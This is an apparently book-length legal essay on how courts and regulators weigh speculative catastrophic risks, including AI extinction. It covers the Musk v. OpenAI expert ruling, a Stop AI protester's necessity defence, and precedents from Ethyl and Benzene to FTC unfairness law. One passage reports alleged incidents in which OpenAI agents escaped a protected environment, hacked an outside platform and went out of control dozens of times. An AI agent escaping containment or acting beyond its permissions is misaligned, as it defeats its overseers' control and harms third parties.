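Local News Matters reported that, at the hearing, OpenAI's lawyer said Russell had put the risk of an existential disaster at 1 to 3 per cent a year over ten years. Musk's lawyers gave no figure and said they cited industry leaders' estimates only to show that the risk existed. The judge's order, however, does not mention the yearly figure and records that Russell adopted none of the probabilities he had cited.

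The lawyer's figure shows why OpenAI was worried. A risk of 1 per cent a year adds up to about 10 per cent over ten years (1 − 0.99¹⁰), and a risk of 3 per cent to about 26 per cent. OpenAI's lawyer argued that jurors might start to fear for themselves and their families. Every juror has a stake in human extinction, so a court can't avoid this problem as it can in a pollution case, by choosing jurors from outside the polluted town.

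The exclusion was still broader than the reasons for it, because the judge granted OpenAI's motion on the whole of Russell's fourth opinion. As he summarised it, that opinion is that the risks could become catastrophic if neglected, and it contains no number. The judge had already let him say that the risks were substantial. She could have struck out the borrowed probabilities and kept this statement.

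### The exchange of 30 April

After the trial had begun, but before the jury came in, Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, tried again to have the jury hear about extinction risk. According to NTD's *OpenAI Trial Disallows Testimony on AI Extinction Scenarios* (2026), he called it ironic to keep scientifically accepted risks from the jury and said, "We all could die because of AI." Gonzalez Rogers replied that many people would not want to put humanity's future in Musk's hands either, and pointed out that he had a company in the same field. She did not let Russell testify about extinction or catastrophe.

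"This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence," she told him, adding that a federal court might hold such a trial one day.

In March she had objected to Russell's evidence, but now she objected mainly to the subject of extinction risk. Better evidence would have answered only the March objection. The chance of extinction, whether 1 per cent or 20 per cent, does not affect whether OpenAI broke a promise to Musk, so even an excellent estimate would have added little to his case.

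She also told Molo that Russell could testify to "the risks I've found credible". Her written order did not reject extinction as a credible risk, although the remark sounds that way out of context. A judge is not supposed to exclude an expert merely for reaching a conclusion the judge finds hard to believe, and she had said as much about another witness in the same order.

### What the jury heard

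Russell testified on 4 May, for a fee of $5,000 an hour. He listed dangers including discrimination, lost jobs, misinformation and emotional attachments that lead some chatbot users into psychosis, according to SecurityWeek's *Worries About AI's Risks to Humanity Loom Over the Trial*. He also told the jurors that the first company to develop AGI would gain a large and growing lead. eWeek's *Stuart Russell's 'Tension' Warning Shows the Gap in Musk's OpenAI Case* (2026) adds to the list cyberattacks and misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims its makers did not intend. Russell saw a "tension" between the pursuit of AGI and safety.

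His larger fears about extinction did not come up in open court, according to AIChief's *Elon Musk's only expert witness at the OpenAI trial*. But the jurors had already heard about extinction from Musk, who testified that he had worried AI "could also kill everyone". A witness may explain his own motives without proving that his fear was justified. Jurors therefore heard the claim from a businessman who had a rival company and no scientific evidence. The professor could have explained it, and OpenAI could have challenged him on it, but he was not allowed to discuss it. This is a real drawback of the ruling, although the jury did not need to decide whether Musk was right.

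None of this affected the result. On 18 May, after deliberating for less than two hours, the nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. They applied a three-year time limit and did not rule on whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). The verdict was advisory, but the judge immediately agreed with it and dismissed the claims.

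The jury was advisory, but the judge had always said that she would accept its verdict, according to WNYC's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*. The jurors' reactions therefore mattered in practice, so she had reason to protect them from prejudice.

The ruling on Russell is thus one trial judge's decision about evidence in a dispute over a charity. It does not bind any other judge, and another could reasonably have admitted the fourth opinion without its numbers. She made no finding on how likely an AI catastrophe is. Anyone who cites the order as proof that courts consider extinction risk unscientific is overreading it, and so is anyone who treats the admission of "substantial risks" as a court's endorsement of Russell's views.

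### How an expert could get an estimate admitted

In the same order, Gonzalez Rogers let Musk's damages expert, Paul Wazzan, testify, although OpenAI and its investor Microsoft said he had used no accepted method and had picked convenient factors. Wazzan estimated that between 50 and 75 per cent of OpenAI's value came from Musk's contributions.

Wazzan had combined four factors: Musk's share of OpenAI's early funding, the stake its founders had proposed for him in 2017, his stake in xAI, and his non-financial contributions. Wazzan's report explained why each mattered and how together they led to the range. The judge wrote that the issue was not whether she agreed with Wazzan. She accepted that a new kind of problem might need a new method, and she left the criticism about convenient factors for the jury to weigh.

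No experiment can measure what share of a company's value one founder created, so Wazzan's range rested heavily on judgement. The order therefore doesn't show that courts reject every number derived from argument. Wazzan presented the range as his own and explained how he reached it, which Russell had not done for the extinction probabilities.

An expert who wanted to give a jury a probability of catastrophe would have to adopt it as her own, list her inputs and their sources, and explain how she combined them. It would help if she had published the estimate before the lawsuit and gave a range that reflected her uncertainty. She would also need a case in which the size of the risk matters, such as a request to stop a training run or a claim for the punitive damages that Weil proposes.

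Even then, her inputs would be weaker than Wazzan's, two of which were shares of money or stock that anyone could look up. Suppose her tests show that a model escapes its restrictions in 2 to 5 per cent of realistic trials, and she puts the chance of an escape leading to a worldwide disaster between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10. Multiplying the low figures gives 1 in 50,000, and multiplying the high ones gives 1 in 200. The top of her range is 250 times the bottom, with a factor of 100 coming from the step she could not test and only 2.5 from the one she measured. A judge who followed *Joiner* might admit the test results and exclude the rest.

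A plaintiff could also use the defendant's own words, because under the federal rules a party's statements are not hearsay when an opponent offers them against that party. According to The Decoder, Altman predicted in 2015 that AI would probably bring about "the end of the world". That remark would survive a hearsay objection more easily than a stranger's estimate, but a court could still exclude it under Rule 403, and an offhand comment is poor evidence of a probability.

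Since the trial, lawsuits have alleged more incidents that can be counted. In November 2026 four advocacy groups, including Public Citizen, a party to the tyre-pressure case, sued five AI developers in a state court in San Francisco. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) alleges that in July hundreds of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) escaped a protected environment and hacked an outside platform, and that OpenAI took days to notice. California then sued OpenAI over the July attack on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. According to YAC News' *California says OpenAI lost control of its AI agents* (2026), the state says the company had lost control of its agents at least 80 times.

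These suits come closer to the trial that Gonzalez Rogers imagined, although they are about incidents that have already happened. The incidents would make it much easier to show that AI systems can escape control, but they provide less evidence about the risk of extinction. If 80 escapes have all ended without a worldwide disaster, and are treated as independent trials, the record is compatible with any chance of disaster per escape from zero to nearly 4 per cent, at the usual 5 per cent significance level. Future systems may also be more dangerous than the ones that escaped.

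### The blockade of OpenAI's office

Wynd Kaufmyn, who taught at City College of San Francisco for more than 40 years, belongs to Stop AI, a group that wants a permanent worldwide ban on superhuman AI. On 22 February 2025, members of the group chained and padlocked the front door of OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco, and several of them, including Kaufmyn, sat down in front of it. The police said they could carry on protesting if they moved a few feet to the public pavement. According to the SF District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business*, they refused, and officers cited them and cut the chain.

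Prosecutors charged Kaufmyn with four misdemeanours: interfering with a business, trespassing with intent to interfere with a business, unlawful assembly, and refusing to disperse at a riot. She did not deny taking part. Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ* reports that she said before the trial that her lawyer, Rose Mishaan, would argue necessity, a defence that excuses a crime committed to prevent a more serious harm.

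The usual example of the necessity defense is a hiker who breaks into a cabin to survive a blizzard. California's standard jury instruction on it has six elements, and the defendant must prove each one more likely than not. The *DxE Amicus Brief*, from an animal rights case, quotes the first element, which requires an emergency. The table applies all six to Kaufmyn.

| What the defendant must prove | What could help Kaufmyn | What could hurt her |
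|---|---|---|
| She acted in an emergency to prevent significant bodily harm or evil to herself or someone else | Warnings of extinction from AI researchers and company heads | No disaster was about to happen that day |
| She had no adequate legal alternative | Earlier warnings had not stopped AI development | She could have protested on the pavement or lobbied politicians |
| Her act did not create a greater danger than the one she avoided | A nonviolent sit-in at a closed office | A chained door can trap people in a fire |
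| She actually believed the act was necessary | Her willingness to go to jail | Very little |
| A reasonable person would also have believed it was necessary | Testimony from an expert such as Russell | Blocking one door may not slow AI development at all |
| She did not substantially contribute to the emergency | She did not work for OpenAI | Very little |

The instruction does not require the harm itself to be more likely than not. If the hiker had a 20 per cent chance of freezing to death, a jury would surely excuse the broken window. In this respect, someone who fears an improbable disaster does better under the defence than under the law of damages, where Buckley recovered nothing for a 1 to 5 per cent risk of death. Kaufmyn's difficulty was the timing of the harm and what else she could have done about it.

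### Imminence

California courts have long required an emergency for the necessity defense, and a ruling on 30 April 2026 shows how strictly they interpret this requirement. In *People v. Hsiung*, a state appeals court held that Wayne Hsiung, a co-founder of the animal rights group Direct Action Everywhere, could not use the defense after leading activists onto poultry farms to remove birds they believed were suffering. The activists had consulted lawyers, hired a vet and trained volunteers well in advance, which the judges thought undermined any claim of an emergency (Simpson, *California Court of Appeal Rejects "Necessity Defense" in Animal Rights Trespass Case*).

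Kaufmyn's blockade has the same weakness. KQED's *OpenAI Critic Arrested for SF Protest Ahead of Activist Group's Criminal Trial* reports that Stop AI had been blocking OpenAI's doors since the previous October and held this blockade on a Saturday, when the offices were closed. Before locking the chain, her co-defendant Guido Reichstadter claimed a "right of necessity" to stop "an imminent threat to our lives". But Kaufmyn later told reporters that she saw a credible risk of extinction within one to three years, and even one year is a long time for an emergency.

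Courts require imminence mainly because a person with time to spare can usually find a lawful way to avoid the harm. Her side can reasonably reply that for some dangers, the last chance to act comes long before the harm. If developers build an AI system that nobody can correct, it would be too late to act once it started killing people, so people would have to act before it was built. Reichstadter made this point when he compared humanity to people being pushed towards a cliff whose edge nobody can locate. The Model Penal Code, an influential draft that American legal scholars completed in 1962, has no separate imminence requirement for necessity.

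The reasoning in *Hsiung* is also open to question, because careful planning shows that a defendant had time to try something else, but not that anything else would have worked.

Still, dropping the requirement would let a defendant set her own deadline. Anyone who fears a distant disaster can say that the point of no return is near, and nobody can check. The emergency element limits such claims, roughly as the German court limited warnings about the collider by demanding a coherent account. In both cases, the court considers the size of the feared disaster only after the person raising it has met another condition. Even on Reichstadter's argument, Kaufmyn would have to explain why that Saturday was the time to act.

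### Lawful alternatives

Under *People v. Miceli*, a California defendant can't get a necessity instruction without substantial evidence that she had no adequate legal alternative and that her belief was reasonable (LexPlug's *People v. Miceli*). Under *People v. Youngblood*, a case about a woman who kept 92 cats in a trailer, necessity is also unavailable if it would contradict a policy the legislature has already set out in a comprehensive scheme for dealing with the harm (LexPlug's *People v. Youngblood*). California had no statute on catastrophic AI risk when Kaufmyn sat down in front of the door, but it passed one, SB 53, that September, so prosecutors could use *Youngblood* against later protesters.

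The federal courts in California are stricter still. In *United States v. Schoon* (1991), the Ninth Circuit considered protesters who had disrupted a tax office over American policy in El Salvador. It held that necessity can never excuse indirect civil disobedience, in which people break a law they do not object to in order to protest something else. It reasoned that such protesters always have a lawful alternative, which is to petition Congress. *Schoon* did not bind the state court that tried Kaufmyn, but under its rule her necessity defense would have failed however good her evidence was, because she did not object to the law of trespass.

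*Hsiung* still left defendants a narrower argument. Some crimes, including trespass with intent to interfere with a business, require a specific intent, and a sincere but mistaken belief that necessity made the trespass lawful may show that the defendant lacked that intent. Hsiung could offer evidence of such a belief because a law professor and a former prosecutor had told him that his plans were legal. Kaufmyn faced the same trespass charge, and Reichstadter's speech about a right of necessity might have helped her show what the group believed, although another member, Sam Kirchner, had used a bullhorn to call the blockade civil disobedience. Daily Journal's *Can you trespass to save a chicken* reports that both sides in *Hsiung* have asked the California Supreme Court to review it.

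### The trial and its gap

The defence wanted to question Altman about the danger of AI, and a member of its team served him with a subpoena in November 2025 while he was on stage at a San Francisco theatre. A judge quashed the subpoena in December. Kaufmyn hoped to reissue it if the court allowed the necessity defence, because Altman had publicly described the worst outcome of AI as "lights out for all of us".

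In June 2026 the jury convicted Kaufmyn on all four counts. She said the verdict surprised her, given Russell's testimony for the defence, according to Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman*. Mishaan said that Judge Michael Begert then dismissed the business interference count on First Amendment grounds. Kaufmyn was sentenced to 14 days in jail, of which she had to serve seven, and ordered to stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's headquarters. IBTimes UK's *Regain Your Humanity* (2026) reports that she is believed to be the first person jailed for an anti-AI protest.

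It is not publicly clear whether Begert let the jury consider necessity. The District Attorney's announcement doesn't mention the defence, and no press report of the trial seems to say whether he instructed the jury on it. The Israeli news site ynet's *הראשונה בעולם* (2026) comes closest, reporting that the jury was not persuaded that her fear justified breaking the law. That report and Russell's appearance suggest that the jurors heard the argument in some form, but neither shows that the judge told them they could acquit her because of it.

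Judges sometimes hear the evidence for a necessity defense before deciding whether to instruct the jury on it. In January 2016, five climate activists went on trial in Washington State for blocking an oil train. The judge let their experts testify about global warming, then ruled that the defendants had not shown that they lacked legal alternatives and told the jury not to consider necessity. The jury acquitted them of obstructing the train and convicted them of trespass. Something similar may have happened to Kaufmyn.

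Stop AI had said that the trial would be the first time a jury of ordinary people was asked about the threat of extinction. If Begert withheld the instruction, the jury never had to answer that question. Even if he gave it, the jurors could have agreed with everything Russell said and still convicted Kaufmyn, because she could have protested on the pavement instead.

### Washington's climate cases

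Higher courts in Washington State have been much more willing to let juries decide such questions. In October 2016 Ken Ward closed a valve on a pipeline carrying Canadian tar sands oil. The trial judge barred him from arguing necessity. His first jury couldn't agree, and a second convicted him of burglary. In *State v. Ward* (2019), an appeals court reversed the conviction because the judge should have let him present that defence to the jury.

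Washington's test has four elements: the defendant reasonably believed the crime was necessary to avoid or minimise a harm, that harm was greater than the harm the crime caused, the defendant did not bring about the threatened harm, and there was no reasonable legal alternative. An emergency is not one of them. The word "minimise" also helps protesters, since closing one valve for a few hours could hardly prevent climate change.

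The court in *Ward* thought a jury could decide whether Ward had any reasonable alternative left. He had campaigned on climate change for some 40 years, mostly by lawful means that had mostly failed, and he offered evidence that civil disobedience had sometimes worked. The Washington Supreme Court reached a similar result in 2021 in the case of George Taylor, a pastor who had blocked coal and oil trains in Spokane. Under *Schoon*, the chance to petition lawmakers is enough to defeat the defence, but in Washington a defendant can answer that he has tried that for years without success.

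Kaufmyn would have had a better chance of reaching the jury under these rules, but her case would still have been weaker than Ward's. She has been an activist for decades, but mostly on other subjects, such as nuclear weapons and American policy in Central America. Stop AI's blockades had begun only a few months before her arrest, so she had much less evidence that lawful campaigning against AI was futile. Ward could also show that he had stopped the flow of oil, while Kaufmyn helped close a nearly empty office.

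Ward and Kaufmyn also feared different kinds of harm. The warming that worried Ward was already under way and scientists had measured it, so he had less need to persuade anyone that the danger was close. Kaufmyn needed an expert to argue that an unprecedented disaster might be near. Under a test with no imminence element, she would not have had to prove when the disaster would come, but she would still have had to show that her belief in it was reasonable.

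A necessity defense can also fail after it reaches a jury. Donald Zepeda tried to shut off a Kinder Morgan oil pipeline in Washington in 2017, and the court let him argue necessity because of earlier cases like Ward's, according to the blog How to Save the World. The jury convicted him in October 2019. Sightline's *Climate Activist Faces Jail Time After Failed Necessity Defense* (2019) reports that the judge sentenced him to 60 days in jail and that he served five.

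## The Ethyl and Benzene cases (1976 and 1980): how much risk a regulator must show

An agency can act on a risk before anyone has an injury to sue over, and Rule 702 does not limit which experts it may consult. The companies it regulates can still challenge it in court, where a judge decides whether it has shown as much danger as its statute requires. The leading decisions on this question came from two disputes of the 1970s, about lead in gasoline and benzene in workplaces.

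### Ethyl and the word "endanger"

Refiners began adding lead to gasoline in 1923 to raise its octane rating, and by the mid-1970s about 90 per cent of American gasoline contained it. The Clean Air Act let the EPA restrict a fuel additive if its emissions "will endanger the public health or welfare". In 1973 the EPA ordered refiners to reduce lead over five years to an average of half a gram per gallon. Manufacturers sued, and a three-judge panel of the D.C. Circuit ruled for them. The full court reheard the case and upheld the rule by five votes to four in *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976).

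Both sides accepted that lead is poisonous in high doses and that people absorb some of it from the air. They disagreed about how much cars added to the lead in people's blood. Most people took in more lead from food than from the air, and some children swallowed flakes of old paint. The EPA had no unexposed group for comparison, because everybody breathed leaded air, and it could not poison people as an experiment.

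The EPA relied instead on several studies taken together. One found that women living 3.7 metres from a major highway had 32 per cent more lead in their blood than women living further away. In another, prisoners who had volunteered breathed heavily leaded air in a sealed chamber for 18 weeks. Their average blood lead rose from about 20 to 37 micrograms per 100 grams of blood, which was below the EPA's warning level of 40. The manufacturers objected that the chamber's air was twice as polluted as the air in the most polluted cities and that the prisoners still hadn't reached the warning level. Judge J. Skelly Wright, writing for the majority, replied that the manufacturers were in effect complaining that the experiment had stopped before it poisoned anyone.

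Wright held that the EPA did not have to prove actual harm. A hurricane endangers a town, he wrote, even if the town escapes undamaged. Ethyl, a maker of lead additives, objected that everyone knows from experience what hurricanes do. Wright replied in a footnote that there are never past disasters to cite as evidence of a new kind of threat, and that Congress wanted regulation to precede "any threatened, albeit unprecedented, disaster".

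Ethyl also argued that the harm must at least be probable. Wright rejected this too, because he thought danger depends on probability and severity together, so that the risk needed to justify regulation is "inversely proportional to the harm to be avoided". As a formula, the lowest probability that justifies action is

p = k / H,

where H is the size of the harm and k is a constant. Suppose an agency may act on a 10 per cent chance that a product will kill 1,000 people, which makes k equal to 100 expected deaths. It may then also act on a 1 in 10,000 chance of 1 million deaths, or a 1 in 80 million chance that all 8 billion people will die.

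The last figure shows how the formula could lead to Pascal's mugging. Wright saw this problem and wrote that the principle "must be confined to reasonable limits". He cited an earlier ruling that allowed the nuclear regulator to deal only briefly with the worst kind of reactor accident because it was so unlikely. But he did not say how unlikely a disaster has to be before an agency should ignore it.

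The majority also allowed an agency working at the edge of scientific knowledge to rely on suspected relationships between facts and on "theoretical projections from imperfect data", though not on "hunches or wild guesses". Wright drew on *Reserve Mining v. EPA* (1975), in which a company had been dumping asbestos-like waste into Lake Superior, a source of drinking water. The court in that case found a danger based on a medical theory it called "acceptable but unproved". Because the risk was uncertain, the court gave the company a reasonable time to stop dumping instead of closing the plant at once.

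Judge Malcolm Wilkey, joined by two other dissenters, said the majority had granted "the plainest license for the wildest speculation". He thought only past harm, whether observed over fifty years of leaded gasoline use or in the laboratory, could convincingly prove future harm. Professional gamblers assess risks from facts, he wrote, and would smile at any other theory. He compared the EPA's reasoning to a chain from the fuel tank to the bloodstream and found several links missing. For example, the EPA said a significant portion of urban adults had too much lead in their blood, but a study of 1,935 adults in seven cities had found at most three at or above the warning level. The EPA had not explained why it disregarded that result, and it had relied on new studies that most of the companies had no real chance to criticise.

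Wilkey's complaints about explanation and procedure were reasonable, and an agency that wants to act on thin evidence should take them seriously. But his demand for past harm goes too far, because an agency that had to meet it could never prevent the first disaster of a given kind. Later evidence also favoured the EPA. As refiners used less lead between 1976 and 1980, the average lead level in Americans' blood fell by about 37 per cent. US health authorities now consider 3.5 micrograms per decilitre high for a young child, less than a tenth of the EPA's old warning level. The EPA's success with lead doesn't show that such suspicions are usually right, and those about Bendectin, the morning sickness drug, turned out to be wrong.

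Congress sided with Wright in 1977, when it rewrote several parts of the Clean Air Act to cover pollution that, in the EPA's judgment, "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger" the public.

### Benzene and significant risk

Benzene, an ingredient of gasoline and many solvents, causes leukaemia at high doses. In 1978 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) lowered the legal limit in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. It reasoned that nobody had proved that any level of exposure to a carcinogen was safe, so it should set the limit as low as industry could manage. Under this policy, OSHA did not need evidence that benzene caused leukaemia at 10 parts per million.

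There was little such evidence. Turkish shoemakers had developed leukaemia, for instance, but they had breathed benzene at 150 to 650 parts per million. The best evidence on low doses came from Dow Chemical, which found three leukaemia deaths among 594 workers whose exposure had apparently never exceeded 9 parts per million. At normal rates, 0.2 deaths would be expected and the chance of three or more would be about 1 in 900, so luck is a poor explanation. But the three men had probably also worked with other suspected carcinogens, and Dow had found no leukaemia deaths among workers with much heavier benzene exposure.

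The U.S. Supreme Court struck down the new limit in 1980 by five votes to four, with no majority opinion. Justice Stevens wrote in the lead opinion that a safe workplace need not be free of all risk, since people don't consider driving or breathing city air unsafe. OSHA therefore had to find that benzene posed a significant risk at the existing limit before lowering it. Instead, OSHA had left it to industry to prove that some level was safe. Thirty years later, Germany's Constitutional Court raised a similar objection when the woman who had warned about the collider wanted scientists to refute her.

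Justice Rehnquist cast the fifth vote for a different reason. He thought Congress had unconstitutionally left OSHA to decide whether the cost of preventing deaths could ever justify allowing them.

### Between one in a billion and one in a thousand

Stevens gave two examples to explain "significant". If the odds are one in a billion that a person will die of cancer from a drink of chlorinated water, the risk is clearly not significant. If the odds are one in a thousand that regularly inhaling gasoline vapour will be fatal, a reasonable person might well consider the risk significant. The second risk is a million times the first, and he did not say at what point between them a risk becomes significant.

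The examples are also hard to compare directly, because the first is the risk from a single drink of water and the second is the risk from regular exposure to gasoline vapour. Five drinks a day for 70 years is about 128,000 drinks. At one in a billion each, the total risk is about 1 in 7,800, only about eight times smaller than the risk from gasoline vapour. The judges in *NRDC* made a similar mistake when they mixed annual and lifetime risks of skin cancer.

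Benzene itself falls between the two figures. A witness for the industry had calculated that existing exposures would cause at most two deaths every six years among about 30,000 workers. The yearly risk to each worker is then

2 / (30,000 × 6) = 1 in 90,000.

Over 45 years of work, this comes to 1 in 2,000, or about 15 deaths among the 30,000 workers. That is half the risk Stevens thought a reasonable person might act on, and 500,000 times the one he dismissed. OSHA could probably have defended a finding that such a risk was significant, but it had rejected the witness's calculation because it thought the data too poor for any estimate. It lost because it had made no finding of significant risk, and the Court never decided whether 1 in 2,000 was enough.

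If the lifetime risk had instead been 1 in 1 million, the expected number of deaths among the same workers would have been 0.03, which few people would call a significant workplace danger. The difficult cases lie between these two levels of risk, and an agency has to defend its choice in each of them.

The rule's cost helps explain why Justice Stevens was sceptical of it in the lead opinion. OSHA estimated that industry would have to spend $266 million on equipment, about $200 million on first-year operating costs and $34 million in each later year. Over 45 years that is nearly $2 billion, or about $130 million for each of the 15 deaths, even if the new limit prevented all of them. Stevens did not decide whether OSHA had to weigh costs against benefits. In 1981, in a case about cotton dust, the U.S. Supreme Court held that OSHA did not have to. Once OSHA has found a significant risk, it must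 reduce the risk as far as is feasible.

### How cautious an agency may be

Stevens denied that his test was a "mathematical straitjacket". OSHA could decide, within reason, what level of risk was significant, and it did not have to calculate an exact probability or reach scientific certainty. It could also make cautious assumptions if a body of reputable scientists supported them, "risking error on the side of overprotection rather than underprotection". Even where exposure was below the legal limit, OSHA could require employers to monitor the air and test workers' health to check its assumptions.

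Justice Powell's separate opinion matters more for risks that nobody can measure. He thought OSHA should quantify a risk when good methods exist, but that when they don't, it could find a significant risk from "the weight of expert testimony and opinion". The four dissenters did not demand numbers either, so at least five of the nine justices would have let an agency act on expert judgement alone. But Powell thought OSHA had not adequately shown that a reasonable estimate was impossible, or that the risk was significant.

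Justice Thurgood Marshall, writing for the dissenters, found no "significant risk" requirement in the statute. He accused the justices who joined the lead opinion of replacing Congress's judgement about worker safety with their own, and he was confident that the decision would not last. When evidence is uncertain, an agency must either act against a danger that may be small or wait while people may be dying, and Marshall thought facts alone could not settle that choice. Congress had told OSHA to protect workers even when definitive information was unavailable.

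OSHA still makes findings of significant risk. But later events support Marshall's warning about delay. In 1987, with better studies, OSHA imposed the same limit of 1 part per million. The old limit of 10 parts per million had stayed in force until then. OSHA estimated that a working lifetime at that level would cause about 95 extra leukaemia deaths per 1,000 workers, which is 190 times the risk implied by the industry's calculation.

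Marshall was probably right about what Congress meant, since the statute says that "no employee" should suffer material impairment and limits this goal only by feasibility. But the threshold is useful as a general policy, because an agency that treats every possible danger alike has no good way to decide which to deal with first. OSHA's approach would have applied equally to thousands of suspected carcinogens.

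### A risk nobody can put a number on

In December 2001 the owner of the Diablo Canyon nuclear power plant in California applied to store more spent fuel there, in 140 steel and concrete casks. Local residents wanted the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to study what a terrorist attack on the casks would do. They relied on the National Environmental Policy Act, as Wagner and Sancho later did in the collider case. The Commission refused, partly because it said that no method could quantify the likelihood of an attack.

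In *San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2006), Judge Sidney Thomas of the Ninth Circuit rejected this argument. He wrote that even without knowing the probability of an attack, analysts can work out how attackers might strike, which parts of the site are vulnerable and how much radiation would escape. The Commission already did such work elsewhere. Its policy on severe accidents recommended scenarios and expert judgement where data were scarce, and it had begun a "top to bottom" security review after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Thomas found it hard to see how the threat of an attack could justify that review yet be too speculative to mention in an environmental report.

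He did not say that agencies must study every frightening possibility. The Ninth Circuit had earlier let the Air Force build an emergency radio network without analysing nuclear war, because it found the connection between the network and a war too remote. The residents' argument was more direct. They said the casks would be a target and would make an attack on the plant more likely.

The victory was limited, because the statute requires agencies to study dangers but not to prevent them. The Commission wrote a supplement to its environmental assessment, and the residents sued again to challenge its adequacy and get a closed hearing with access to secret security information. They lost (Thomas, 2011, *San Luis Obispo Mothers v. NRC*). In a later case, *San Diego Navy Broadway Complex Coalition v. USDOD*, the Ninth Circuit applied the 2006 ruling to the redevelopment of a Navy site in downtown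 San Diego and found that the government had done enough.

In 2009 the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court in Philadelphia, disagreed with the 2006 ruling. New Jersey wanted the Commission to consider the effects of an air attack on the Oyster Creek nuclear plant before relicensing it for another twenty years. According to Legal Planet's *NEPA and terrorism* (2009), the court held that these effects were too remote and speculative to count as caused by the relicensing. The judges borrowed this idea from accident law, where a criminal's independent decision can break the link between a careless act and an injury. Legal Planet found the ruling troubling because the court had not considered the purposes of the environmental statute.

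The two courts differed more about causation than about numbers. The Third Circuit treated terrorists as independent people whose choices make a harm speculative, much as the Supreme Court later treated surveillance officials in *Clapper*. The Ninth Circuit's approach seems better suited to planning, since an engineer who expects attackers can build stronger casks even if the law would blame the attackers for the damage. An AI developer who expects criminals to steal a model can likewise secure it better.

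### The European version

European judges have set a clear rule for what precaution requires. In 1998 the European Union banned virginiamycin, an antibiotic farmers added to feed to make animals grow faster. Officials feared that it would breed resistant bacteria, which could spread to people and make related medicines useless. Pfizer, the only manufacturer, pointed out that the EU's own scientific committee had found no immediate risk to public health in Denmark, the country that had raised the concern.

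In *Pfizer Animal Health v. Council* (2002), the EU's Court of First Instance ruled against Pfizer, holding that authorities need not wait until science has fully demonstrated a danger. But they may not act on a purely hypothetical risk or on "mere conjecture". The available scientific data must adequately support the concern, even if they do not settle it. Officials may also reject their scientific advisers' conclusion if they give reasons of comparable scientific quality.

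This rule falls between *Ethyl* and a demand for proof. It did not require a count of patients harmed by virginiamycin, but scientists did know that bacteria can become resistant and exchange genes. A warning about AI could meet part of the standard if tests showed that existing models resist correction. A warning based only on imagined future systems would probably fail. If a regulator extrapolated from experiments on current models to slightly more capable ones, the court would have to decide how much extrapolation the standard allows.

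### Who decides what "danger" means now

Wright said in *Ethyl* that he owed "great deference" to the EPA's reading of its own statute. Judges can no longer rely on that reason, because the Supreme Court held in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024) that they must decide for themselves what a statute means. But Wright also thought the EPA's reading was correct, so *Ethyl* doesn't depend wholly on deference. And *Loper Bright* still allows Congress to give an agency discretion, for example by telling it to act when "in its judgment" a danger exists. The judge then checks that the agency has stayed within its authority and explained its decision.

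In environmental review, courts have moved in the other direction, towards more deference to agencies. *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025) concerned an 88-mile railway to carry crude oil out of a basin in Utah. A lower court had faulted the government for saying too little about the extra drilling and refining that the line might cause. All eight justices who took part rejected that ruling. The majority told judges to defer substantially to agencies on the scope of environmental studies, and said that agencies need not study the effects of separate projects.

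*Mothers for Peace* can remain good law after that ruling, since an attack on the casks would release radiation from the project that the Commission had approved. But a judge would now be more reluctant to overrule an agency that called the attack too remote. Thomas had also cited a federal rule that required agencies to consider unlikely but catastrophic effects if credible evidence supported them. The Trump administration rescinded that rule in 2025, along with the other government-wide rules on environmental review.

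In 2009, after *Massachusetts v. EPA*, the EPA found that greenhouse gases endanger public health and welfare, and this endangerment finding became the legal basis for its limits on emissions from cars. Industry groups complained that the agency had not said what concentration of the gases was dangerous. In 2012 the D.C. Circuit, relying on *Ethyl*, held that the EPA did not need to give a number.

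The EPA repealed the finding in February 2026, and with it the limits for cars. It argued mainly that the relevant part of the Clean Air Act covers pollution that hurts people through local or regional exposure, and that Congress had never clearly told the agency to deal with global warming. It had also attacked the climate science when it proposed the repeal. Health and environmental groups challenged the repeal in the D.C. Circuit within days, and a coalition of states followed.

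*Loper Bright* helps both sides in that litigation. The EPA can argue that the best reading of the statute matters more than what the agency thought in 2009, but judges owe no deference to the new reading. The EPA has a stronger argument from *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), where the Supreme Court required clear permission from Congress before an agency takes a step of vast economic and political importance. An agency that used a general safety statute to stop the training of AI models would face the same objection, even if it had strong evidence of danger.

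### "Likely" injury and the Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers and competition, already has a general power to treat a business practice as unfair if it "causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers". Consumers must also have no reasonable way to avoid the injury, and the benefits must not outweigh it.

The FTC and the courts have disagreed about what "likely" means. LabMD, a medical laboratory, had exposed a file containing personal details of about 9,300 people on a file-sharing network. Nobody had shown that a thief misused it. An administrative judge dismissed the case because he took "likely" to mean probable. In 2016 the commissioners reversed him, holding that a practice can be likely to cause substantial injury even when the probability is low, if the possible injury is large. This was essentially Wright's reasoning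 in *Ethyl*. Later that year a federal appeals court in Atlanta doubted the commissioners' reading, because it did not think "likely" could include something with a low likelihood. In 2018 the same court threw out the FTC's order as too vague and left the question open.

Suppose that an AI product has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster that kills 10 million people, so that the expected loss is 10,000 lives. The FTC could call that injury likely on the commissioners' reading but not on the appeals court's, because there is a 99.9 per cent chance that the disaster will not happen. The court has the better argument about what "likely" means in ordinary English. Although the commissioners' reading is better safety policy, after *Loper Bright* that will not persuade a judge who thinks the word is clear.

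In October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* that the FTC had asked for documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. At this stage the FTC does not have to prove that any injury is likely. Courts generally enforce such subpoenas if the subject is within the agency's authority and the documents are reasonably relevant.

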